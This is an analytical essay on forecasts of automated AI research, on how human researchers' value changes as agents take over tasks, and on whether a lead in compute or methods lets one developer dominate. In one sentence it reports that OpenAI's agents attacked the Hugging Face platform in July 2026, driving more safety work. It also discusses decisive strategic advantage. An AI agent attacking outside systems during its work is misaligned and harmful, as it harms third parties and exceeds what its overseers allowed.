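In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced AI 2027's method with the AI Futures Model, which treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Better coding lets a laboratory run experiments sooner, and better research taste lets it learn more from each one.

The original version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how long AI's research taste will take to match the best human researcher's, at which point AI can do all of the research. After that, gains in coding matter less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. A fast takeoff therefore depends mainly on AI's research taste continuing to improve beyond the human range.

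This model combines the two accounts. Automated coding speeds up human-style research, while research taste far beyond the best researcher's could be a new ability. However, taste in the model improves smoothly as effective compute grows, so the model cannot represent an ability that appears without warning.

The separation made a fast takeoff look less likely. In AI 2027, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model with Lifland's median inputs, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings would take about 17 months at AI 2027's rate and 45 months at the new model's. The inputs are so uncertain that the doublings still speed up in 38% of the simulations. In the full model, growing compute and better coding also speed up progress.

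The new model also predicted automated coding about three to five years later than AI 2027 did, mainly because partly automated research speeds up progress less in the new model. The old method implied that an AI that doubled the pace of software research would keep it doubled indefinitely, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It also left out experiment compute, and that omission accounted for about one year of the difference.

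According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff after coding is automated mostly because they expect AI's research taste to improve at different rates. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimate of this rate was 3 on the forecasting model's scale. Lifland raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing unpublished tests by P-Zero Research. Preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on questions of research taste with checkable answers. People and AI are easiest to compare on such questions, but these may leave out much of what makes a good researcher valuable.

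METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the earlier model for relying on time horizons to forecast automated coding. In the earlier model, one input determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. Changing that input can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and nobody can measure it well. METR's simpler model does not use this input, but it also does not separate research taste from engineering, so it cannot forecast takeoff after full automation.

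### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, which had been 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

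By August, the AI Futures Project had added a multiplier forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In Kokotajlo's central estimates, uplift was 2, the gain above 1 would double every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

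The result depends heavily on the starting uplift. The wait falls to 13 months if uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, but is almost three years if it was only 1.2. The threshold matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. This makes uplift a better basis for a forecast than time horizons, provided companies can measure it.

Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been biased towards confirming what they already believed. They also added the time needed to train a new model, which lowered their estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff. All their dates assume that neither governments nor companies slow AI down.

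The forecasters also estimated in August that AI progress was running at about 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. According to thezvi, this put AI progress several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. The two comparisons use different evidence, since the August estimate averaged many predictions about the world, including public interest in AI, while METR's covers only Anthropic.

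In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's finding implies a very large speed-up for researchers. She starts with a speed-up of four to nine times, close to the range derived earlier for a doubling of overall progress. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing to maintain the new pace. If the acceleration then compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. This last step is the weakest because it assumes a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself.

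The forecasters behind AI 2027 updated their dates again after the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which implies that their estimate is 50% or above. That would be a large change from April, when Kokotajlo did not expect even an automated coder until mid-2028. Thezvi complains that many people were reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had already said in public.

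Until recently, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, partly because AI has progressed rapidly in fields with checkable answers. In lectures presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano likewise expects AI to automate AI research much as it has automated mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is weakest for large training runs, which cost far more to check than proofs.

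thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports Christiano's new forecast in Patel's words. The forecast may not fit Christiano's 2018 test, which was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon began to double every year, no four-year doubling would have come first. AI's abilities could still develop gradually, as his new view holds, with the economy responding too late to give the warning he once expected.

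In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil disagree less than Patel had expected. The forecasts below refer to different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated in about 2032 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Median of mid-2030 for an automated coder |
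| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | One-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same event; median of 2040 for full automation |

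METR's finding should bring forward both kinds of forecast. On the faster-research view, doubling the pace cuts four years of remaining research to two, and further acceleration shortens the time again. On the new-ability view, the same doubling cuts the median wait in the earlier example from 3.1 years to 1.6 but leaves a 10% chance of waiting more than five years. Someone who thinks the crucial discovery depends little on faster research has much less reason to change their forecast.

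### Observations that would favour each account

Both accounts allow for faster progress, but they differ in what should accompany it.

| Observation | On the multiplier view | On the new-ability view |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress as staff work faster | Rises with staff speed, within the limits set by compute | Can jump while staff speed barely changes |
| Changes that improve each new model | Many modest gains that staff could have found | A few large gains that no one on the staff would have found |
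| Experiments needed for each large gain | Stay about the same or increase as ideas get harder to find | Fall sharply because AI chooses or interprets experiments better |
| AI that can finish engineering projects lasting years | Speeds up research even without better ideas | Helps only modestly until AI also has better ideas |
| Errors in forecasts based on trends | Mostly small and gradual | Occasionally very large, in either direction |

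The first row can be tested numerically. Suppose AI makes staff four times as fast this year and eight times as fast next year. If experiment compute stays fixed and ideas do not get much harder to find, overall progress should be about 30% to 40% faster next year than this year, based on Redwood Research's labour exponent and the shares of progress used earlier. A threefold rise in the rate of progress would suggest that AI had contributed something besides speed. If progress did not accelerate, the likely explanation would be a bottleneck or a missing ability.

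We may soon be able to test the fourth row. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the horizon may still be only hours or days. If AI companies then progress much faster while people still supply most of the ideas, engineering was their main bottleneck. If AI completes such projects but the overall pace barely changes, the companies need better ideas, more compute or more reliable agents. Giving some teams more compute for experiments would help show which, since teams that lack good ideas would gain little from it.

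## What human researchers are worth under each account

In economists' terms, AI complements a researcher if more AI makes an extra hour of her work more valuable, and substitutes for her if it makes that hour less valuable.

The same AI agent can make one researcher on a team more valuable and another less valuable. A researcher who tests ways of filtering training text can use it to try several filters in the time one used to take, so her skill at picking the next filter affects many more experiments. Her colleague writes the code for everyone's experiments but doesn't choose them, and the agent can do his job for the price of the compute. Most researchers do some of each kind of work, so the effect on their value depends on what they do besides coding and on whether AI learns to do that too.

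### The value of one more researcher

Tadepalli's model, in which AI can do a share α of research tasks, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Take the value of human labour to be the research output a laboratory gains from a little more of it, per unit added. From his formula, this value is

(R(1 − α) / L)^(1/σ)

where R is research output, L is human labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The figures below are not in Tadepalli's paper. They follow from his formula with σ at 0.61 and one unit of human labour, and they are illustrative. Without AI, the value is 1.

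| Share of tasks AI can do | Value of human labour with 10 units of AI labour | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 65% | 4.2 | 10 |
| 87% | 1.8 | 25 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 23 |
| 95% | 1 | 12 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour raises the value of human labour from about 3.5 to 5.2. Labour becomes plentiful for AI's half of the tasks but stays scarce for the other half, which limits overall progress. Each extra person eases that shortage.

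Wider automation can raise or lower the value of a human researcher. With 10 units of AI labour, raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 90% cuts that value from about 3.5 to 1.2, but with 100 units the same change raises it to about 23. Multiplying the units of AI labour by the share of tasks left to people gives a rough guide to how scarce people are. Ten units times 10% is 1, which means that each automated task gets about as much AI labour as each remaining task gets human labour, so people are no scarcer than agents. With 100 units the result is 10, and people are very scarce.

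The value can therefore peak shortly before it falls sharply, so rising pay for researchers is poor evidence that their jobs are safe. With 100 units of AI labour, the value reaches about 25 when AI can do 87% of the tasks, and is back to 1 at 99%. The fall from 25 to 1 would take about a year if AI labour stayed at 100 units, time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, and each doubling removed 60% of the remaining human work, as Tadepalli estimates.

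AI labour will not stay fixed. On these assumptions, it would have to grow about 2.5-fold every 131 days to keep people as scarce as before. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day in October 2026, 11 times as many as in May. If an hour of agent work is still worth as much as it was in May, people at OpenAI are probably still becoming more valuable. But part of the growth in agent use came from researchers who had hardly used agents before, and it can't continue at that rate without many more chips.

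Even where a researcher's value is lowest, she adds as much output as she did before AI. But one more unit of AI labour adds just as much, so a company has no reason to pay her more than that unit costs. Her effect on the pace of progress also shrinks, because researchers and agents duplicate one another's work. If λ, which measures how much extra labour helps, is 0.6 and AI can do 87% of the tasks, an extra researcher in the 100-unit laboratory speeds up progress about five times as much as she would have without AI. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, she speeds it up only a sixth as much as she would have without AI.

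The table assumes that every researcher can do every task. A researcher who can do only the tasks AI can do adds no more than another unit of AI labour would. With half the tasks automated and 10 units of AI labour, that is about 0.08, a small fraction of what they added before automation. A researcher who can do the remaining tasks adds 3.5, more than three times as much as before.

### When people could not have found the result

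All of this concerns tasks that people can do. On the new-ability view, the important work is work that people can't do, so adding more people to it achieves nothing. People could still choose the problem, check the answer and provide the chips.

Choosing problems may be valuable, but it doesn't employ many people, since a few good mathematicians can list more open questions than a laboratory has the compute to attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects people to keep setting the goals of automated research, and expects a handful of people to do work that once took huge organisations. Each of those few might be worth more than any researcher today, while most of their former colleagues would have to find other work.

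Checking is a larger job, and how long it lasts depends on whether people can judge a result without following how AI reached it. Staff can confirm that a training method works by training a model with it, and they can use Lean to check a proof. Some results can't be tested this way, however. If an AI argues that a new kind of model will remain under control once it is far more capable, the laboratory can't safely find out by building it. Approval from people who can't follow the argument adds no information about whether it is right. A company or a law may still require a human signature, which would keep people in the job after their skill had stopped mattering.

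Providing resources is hardly research, and the people who do it are usually executives. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused, or got too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. In either case, if AI came up with the ideas, the executive who grants the credits would be needed for longer than the researcher who applies for them.

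### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In November 2026, OpenAI published a survey that asked its researchers how much they would sacrifice so as not to lose the best coding agents for three months. Asked about compute, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's supply, and asked separately about headcount, a median of 40%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

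The headcount question is close to Redwood Research's definition of parallel labour acceleration. A team that is equally happy with 60% of its people plus agents, or with all of its people and no agents, treats the agents as multiplying its staff by about 1.7. That is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, and below the three- to fourfold speed-up of staff that METR's findings at Anthropic imply. Extra speed is worth more than extra people, so converting one measure to the other would widen the gap.

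The companies differ, but probably not by that much. Researchers may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, even in a hypothetical question. The low figure may also reflect things colleagues supply that an agent doesn't, such as knowledge of why an earlier project failed.

If losing 30% of compute hurts as much as losing 40% of staff, as the two answers together imply, then labour gets an exponent of about 0.41 and compute 0.59 in a formula like Redwood Research's. Redwood Research uses 0.55 for the speed of labour rather than its quantity, so a somewhat lower figure for headcount makes sense. This comparison treats the medians from two separate questions as one typical researcher's view, which they may not be.

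The survey measures the total value of agents, but not whether they have made an additional researcher more or less valuable, which is what matters for hiring. To find that out, OpenAI would have to ask teams how much compute they would give up for one more colleague, first with agents and then without. The closest evidence is an internal poll, described by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help together with a 2024 model. That suggests AI can substitute for an assistant, but it doesn't show what the engineer would add to a team that already has the newest model.

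Researchers also differ greatly in how much they use agents. The table shows their daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The August figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and the rest come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| 2026 | Median researcher | Researcher at the 90th percentile | Ratio |
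|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | About 12 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | 7 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 10 |

OpenAI concludes that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true in dollars, but their ratio to the median researcher was higher in August than in October, if the August figures are comparable. At October's rates, 250 working days would come to $600,000 a year for the median researcher and $5.75 million for the researcher at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

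This spread may reflect differences in how well researchers direct agents. If good judgement makes each agent more useful, the people with the best judgement should run the most agents, and the company should give them more compute. But a researcher may also spend heavily because her experiments split into many parallel parts. More than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once by mid-October, a way of working that suits some projects much better than others. Some of the spending may also go to work that matters little to the project, such as the interactive dashboard that METR (2026) gives as an example in a survey of technical workers. To tell whether heavy users are more skilled, OpenAI would have to compare what heavy and light users achieved.

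### Pay and hiring

The best-known pay offers fit the idea that a few AI researchers are extraordinarily valuable. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to hire leading researchers away from rivals, according to Transformer. If a company spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI has committed to do in 2026, a bonus of that size pays for itself within the year if the recruit makes the compute 0.2% more useful.

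However, the reports date from 2025, when agents did far less of the research, so agents are very unlikely to have caused the offers. Large compute budgets are enough to explain them. A recruit may also bring knowledge of a rival's methods, which would be worth paying for even if the recruit never had another good idea.

Competition for staff continued into 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* mentions that OpenAI reportedly dropped the holding period on new employees' shares, probably to compete for talent. In the same article, Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's first reasoning models before he left the company, calls pay in the field "pretty crazy these days". He thinks it discourages original research, because people who earn that much don't want to risk their jobs on ideas that are unlikely to work.

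Companies have also kept hiring researchers. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year in the data Tadepalli uses, which mostly predate the recent surge in agent use. At OpenAI, the time staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to both new hires and people who moved from other work, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The growth picked up after July, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The new-ability view expects human work to move towards checking AI, and more capable agents did give people more to check. But this demand came from the agents' misbehaviour, not from discoveries that people couldn't understand.

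AI seems more likely to substitute for junior staff. OpenAI said that by September it had built a research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that researchers now ask fewer questions on an internal help channel, apparently because agents do much of the debugging, and that one team closed its human-staffed support sessions.

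Opinion at Anthropic was more cautious in the spring. METR (2026) notes that in the system card for Mythos Preview, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. More respondents would probably say this of newer models. The sample is too small to settle much, and respondents who think a model could replace a junior colleague may still hire one.

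A company that stops hiring junior researchers may later have too few people with good research judgement. Junior researchers develop that judgement partly by running experiments and learning why the bad ones were bad, and agents now run many of those experiments. The shortage would appear only after some years, and would matter only if human judgement were still valuable by then.

### Is research taste the last scarce input?

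Many researchers expect AI to take over coding and analysis first, with people remaining necessary because they know which questions are worth the compute. OpenAI's staff broadly describe their present work this way. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. The researchers responsible for safety and for post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a finished product, credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

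Greater problem-solving ability does not seem to bring taste automatically. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, the way companies train models could hold back the models' judgement, because a model can learn to please a grader much faster than a company can find out whether a research direction was worth a year's work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations also lacked judgement more than technical skill.

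All this is good evidence that taste is scarce now, but the claim that it will be the last thing to become plentiful needs more evidence. OpenAI's success rates don't support that order. Between August and October, agents completed 58% of analytical tasks on their own, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 29% of those that involved creating environments for training and testing models. On these figures, some kinds of engineering could need people for longer than much of the thinking does. The comparison is incomplete, however, because researchers rarely gave agents any high-level planning, according to Help Net Security, so there is little evidence of how well agents would do it.

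There are also signs that AI's taste is improving. Claude's suggestions for the next step in an investigation got better between late 2025 and April 2026, and Codex contributed key insights to the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One OpenAI researcher still trusted his own judgement over the agents' but had no confidence that he would be able to for long. He may be wrong, but his doubt is notable because he has more reason than most people to believe in his own advantage.

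AI might also reduce the need for research taste without acquiring much of it. If a laboratory can try 700 changes in two days, as Karpathy's agent did, nobody has to guess which 20 will help. Laboratories can't try hundreds of large training runs this way, and choosing which to run becomes harder when agents produce many plausible proposals. Researchers who can predict which small-scale results will hold at full scale should stay valuable longest, unless AI becomes better at it than they are.

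AI may not need to match the best human research taste to replace researchers, because companies don't always act on that taste. Tworek complains that all the major laboratories refine the same technology and that researchers with unusual ideas struggle to find a place. If he is right, an AI needs only to match the cautious choices that a laboratory actually makes. Chen claims that most of OpenAI's compute goes to long-term research. If so, AI would have to meet a higher standard, at least at OpenAI.

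Some of what people call taste is the authority to make decisions. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. They could keep doing so long after an AI could choose better, because the company wants them to. People would then stay in charge even if their skill were not scarce. Compute may well remain a bottleneck for longer than either human skill or human authority.

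OpenAI or Anthropic could compare researchers' judgment with agents' by having both rank the same proposals before each round of medium-sized experiments, then running a few that each group rejected. Without those extra runs, the company would learn only about ideas that the people in charge already liked.

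## Who leads a race under each account

Suppose two AI developers follow the same path, one four months behind the other. One unit of progress is what either would achieve in a month without AI's help. If AI doesn't speed up their work (a multiplier of 1), the leader is four units ahead. After four months at a multiplier of 2, the leader is eight units ahead, and after four months at 10, forty units ahead. The follower speeds up in the same way four months later, so it stays four months behind in calendar time.

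Forty units is close to the gap between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which it released 42 months later. Two companies four months apart could therefore have models that differ about as much as GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra do.

### Changing one assumption at a time

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the lag stays constant only if the late starter has as much research compute at each stage as the leader had at that stage. Because AI companies' compute is growing, this is less than the leader has by the time the late starter reaches that stage. A late starter that matched the leader's current compute would catch up.

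*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. The table applies these assumptions to the four-month example. The results are illustrative and do not appear in the paper.

| Follower's situation | Lag after another year of the leader's work |
|---|---|
| Has the compute the leader had at each stage | 4 months |
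| Has as much compute as the leader on every date | About 2 months |
| Has half the compute the leader had at each stage | 9 months |
| Has a quarter of the compute the leader had at each stage | 16 months |
| Has a quarter of that compute, but the leader's methods leak | Under 5 months |

With a quarter of the compute, the follower works half as fast, so it takes two years to do what the leader did in one. The last row adds what Gan calls diffusion, in which the follower learns from the leader's methods and closes a fixed share of the gap each month, 10.6% in Gan's calibration. The follower has more to learn as the leader gets further ahead, so the lag settles at about 4.7 months, where diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress and its own research supplies the other half.

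Ideas may not keep leaking at that rate once AI does most of the research. Employees would still take methods to new employers only as fast as they change jobs, and a method they learned in spring may be out of date by summer. If the share that leaks each month fell by half, the lag would settle at more than nine months.

So far each developer has used only its own models. Suppose instead that both are working at the old pace when the leader builds an agent that doubles research speed and immediately sells it. The follower doubles its pace too, so the gap stays at four units, but the follower can now cover it in two months. With an agent that made research ten times as fast, it would need 12 days. A leader that keeps its best model internal preserves the four-month lag but gives up revenue that could have paid for more compute. Anthropic already limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help with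 frontier AI research.

### Why compute and an existing lead compound

On the multiplier view, the company with the most compute has the advantage, because chips both run the AI researchers and test their ideas. A company with twice as many chips and software that is twice as efficient can run four times as many AI researchers of the same quality. Their work improves the software again, and better products bring in money for more chips. Experienced staff add to the advantage if they can direct more agents well. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. At that size, another few hundred people would matter mainly for their judgement.

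Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The estimates are in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
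| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By Gan's rule, OpenAI's research would be 1.7 times as fast if both companies used the same share of their chips for it. But OpenAI had around a billion users to serve, and it used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If SpaceXAI had used all of its chips for research, it would have had about 70% as much research compute as OpenAI.

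The ranking could also change quickly, because several of these companies don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI compute and roughly three times what Google DeepMind used. Google could give DeepMind far more chips if it were willing to turn away cloud customers. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents some of its capacity to its AI rivals Anthropic and Google.

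Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. The share held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen. Together they owned about a million H100 equivalents, roughly what Meta's laboratory alone used. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, so it understates what Chinese companies can use.

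The leading laboratories cannot extend their lead indefinitely by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five developers together probably used less than half. They have grown by taking a larger share of the total. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows, or by outbidding one another.

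### When a smaller developer finds the method first

The new-ability view makes the leader harder to predict. Suppose a decisive training method exists, and each of the five developers' chances of finding it first are proportional to the square root of its compute. OpenAI then has a 24% chance and SpaceXAI 14%. The company with the most compute is still the most likely to win, but it is about three times as likely to lose as to win. Adding university groups, start-ups and Chinese companies would lower its chances further.

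This assumes that a small laboratory can find the method. If the new ability appears only in models trained with more compute than anyone has yet used, the largest companies will reach it first, and they have the advantage under both accounts.

Once a company has the method, its lead lasts until the method leaks or a rival finds it independently. If the five developers together have a 20% chance of finding it each year, the four without it would take a median of about four years to find it. Adding a 50% yearly chance of a leak cuts the median lead to ten months. Secrecy would therefore matter much more than how fast rivals can search. Even if the method stays secret, competitors can infer from a striking new product that it exists. Once people knew that an AI had proved OpenAI's result on non-sofic groups, two models that were already on sale proved it too.

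A small company may also struggle to benefit from its discoveries. On December 2025 figures, if SpaceXAI discovered a method that made training ten times as efficient, it would have about 3.5 times OpenAI's effective compute. If the method then leaked and OpenAI adopted it, SpaceXAI would again have only about a third as much as OpenAI. Its best hope would be to use its lead to find the next method before the leak, or to raise enough money for more chips.

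### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on lags comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capability index since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Because closed models improve in jumps, a follower can be only a few months late while the newest model is far ahead of it in score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, about 8 points higher than Kimi. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months.

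Open-weight models are further behind on some kinds of work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trailed by about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture in September 2026, and the best of them trailed by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in October. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

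Comparisons between the United States and China once suggested that a lead in compute matters little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

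Part of this convergence occurs because no model can score more than 100% on a test. A follower will therefore close the gap on an old test even if the leader is still improving just as fast at everything else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a more general version of this argument, in which cheap models catch up with expensive ones because both approach the same upper limit. Time horizons have no upper limit. If horizons double every four months, a follower four months behind always has half the leader's horizon, whether the leader's is 16 hours or 16 weeks.

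The 2024 figures also predate the agents that now do much of the research. If those agents speed up only the companies that have them, other companies may not keep catching up as they did before.

All of these comparisons use released models, which makes the leader's true position hard to see. The first of the three unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic finished training in July, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic had still not released it in early November. If a developer with a seven-month lead held each model back for three months while a follower released its own at once, outsiders would see a lead of only four months. If the follower held its models back longer than the leader did, the public record would exaggerate the lead.

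Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, adds that AI companies run their models with far more compute than the public can, by his loose estimate 10,000 times more. A company may therefore get more research out of a model than its customers do, even when they can use the same one.

### What Anthropic's redactions suggest

According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If this is right, a rival could go faster by reading about Anthropic's work, without more chips, so methods must account for part of Anthropic's lead.

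The redactions don't show whether these methods speed up ordinary research or amount to new abilities, since either would be worth hiding. They may also cover things that would help rivals less than Anthropic fears. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution, since ETV Bharat reported that it planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

Secrecy slows diffusion, but it also hides evidence of how long a lead is. A government that wanted to know whether one company was widening its lead would need access at least as good as METR's. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated research and how fast their models are improving. Regulators could receive this information confidentially, so a reporting rule need not give rivals the roadmap that Anthropic wants to withhold.

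### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought a fast takeoff made such a lead more likely. In the four-month example, the leader finishes before the follower has begun if getting from human-level research to superintelligence takes three months, but the two overlap for nearly the whole process if it takes three years.

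*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that AI could give its first developer a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of "mere months" could be enough because it might separate roughly human-level AI from far superhuman AI. Another argument is that automated factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The paper also quotes a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. There is little sign of this so far, as open-weight models are four months behind the frontier.

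*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets two demanding conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid leap in military power and stop a nuclear-armed state from credibly threatening to retaliate. If the technology spreads gradually, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, other states could keep up well enough to defend themselves.

Even a leader that is forty units ahead has little time to use its lead, because the follower will reach the same point four months later. An AI might design a new missile defence in a week, but nobody can build one across a continent in four months with today's factories. Chan and colleagues note that experiments and supply chains for special materials could hold back even generally superhuman AI. They think a state might more easily turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where it can use a new capability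 almost immediately. If it used a cyberattack to stop its rival's research, the rival would no longer catch up in four months.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a leader is unlikely to get far ahead, because each gain at the frontier costs more than the last and followers can learn from existing models. According to the paper, companies' current security also can't stop determined states from stealing their models, although a thief would still need the skill to use and improve a stolen model. The paper acknowledges that future AI could bring new gains in training efficiency, which might let a leader pull away.

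These objections are stronger against a lead built from many small improvements, which rivals can copy one at a time. A single new method could give its owner an ability that nobody else has even in a weak form, so other states could not have prepared for it. But a rival who learned the secret could gain the whole method at once.

A lead may be dangerous even if it never becomes decisive, because a rival that expects it to has a reason to strike first. On the multiplier view, the rival can see the lead growing by counting data centres. On the new-ability view, it may not learn of the lead until the leader uses it, and it might act on rumour before then.

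### Export controls

The case for limiting a rival country's access to chips is stronger under the multiplier view. With fewer chips, its companies can run fewer AI researchers and test fewer ideas. Under Gan's square-root rule, a country with a tenth of the compute would do its own research about a third as fast and fall further behind each year.

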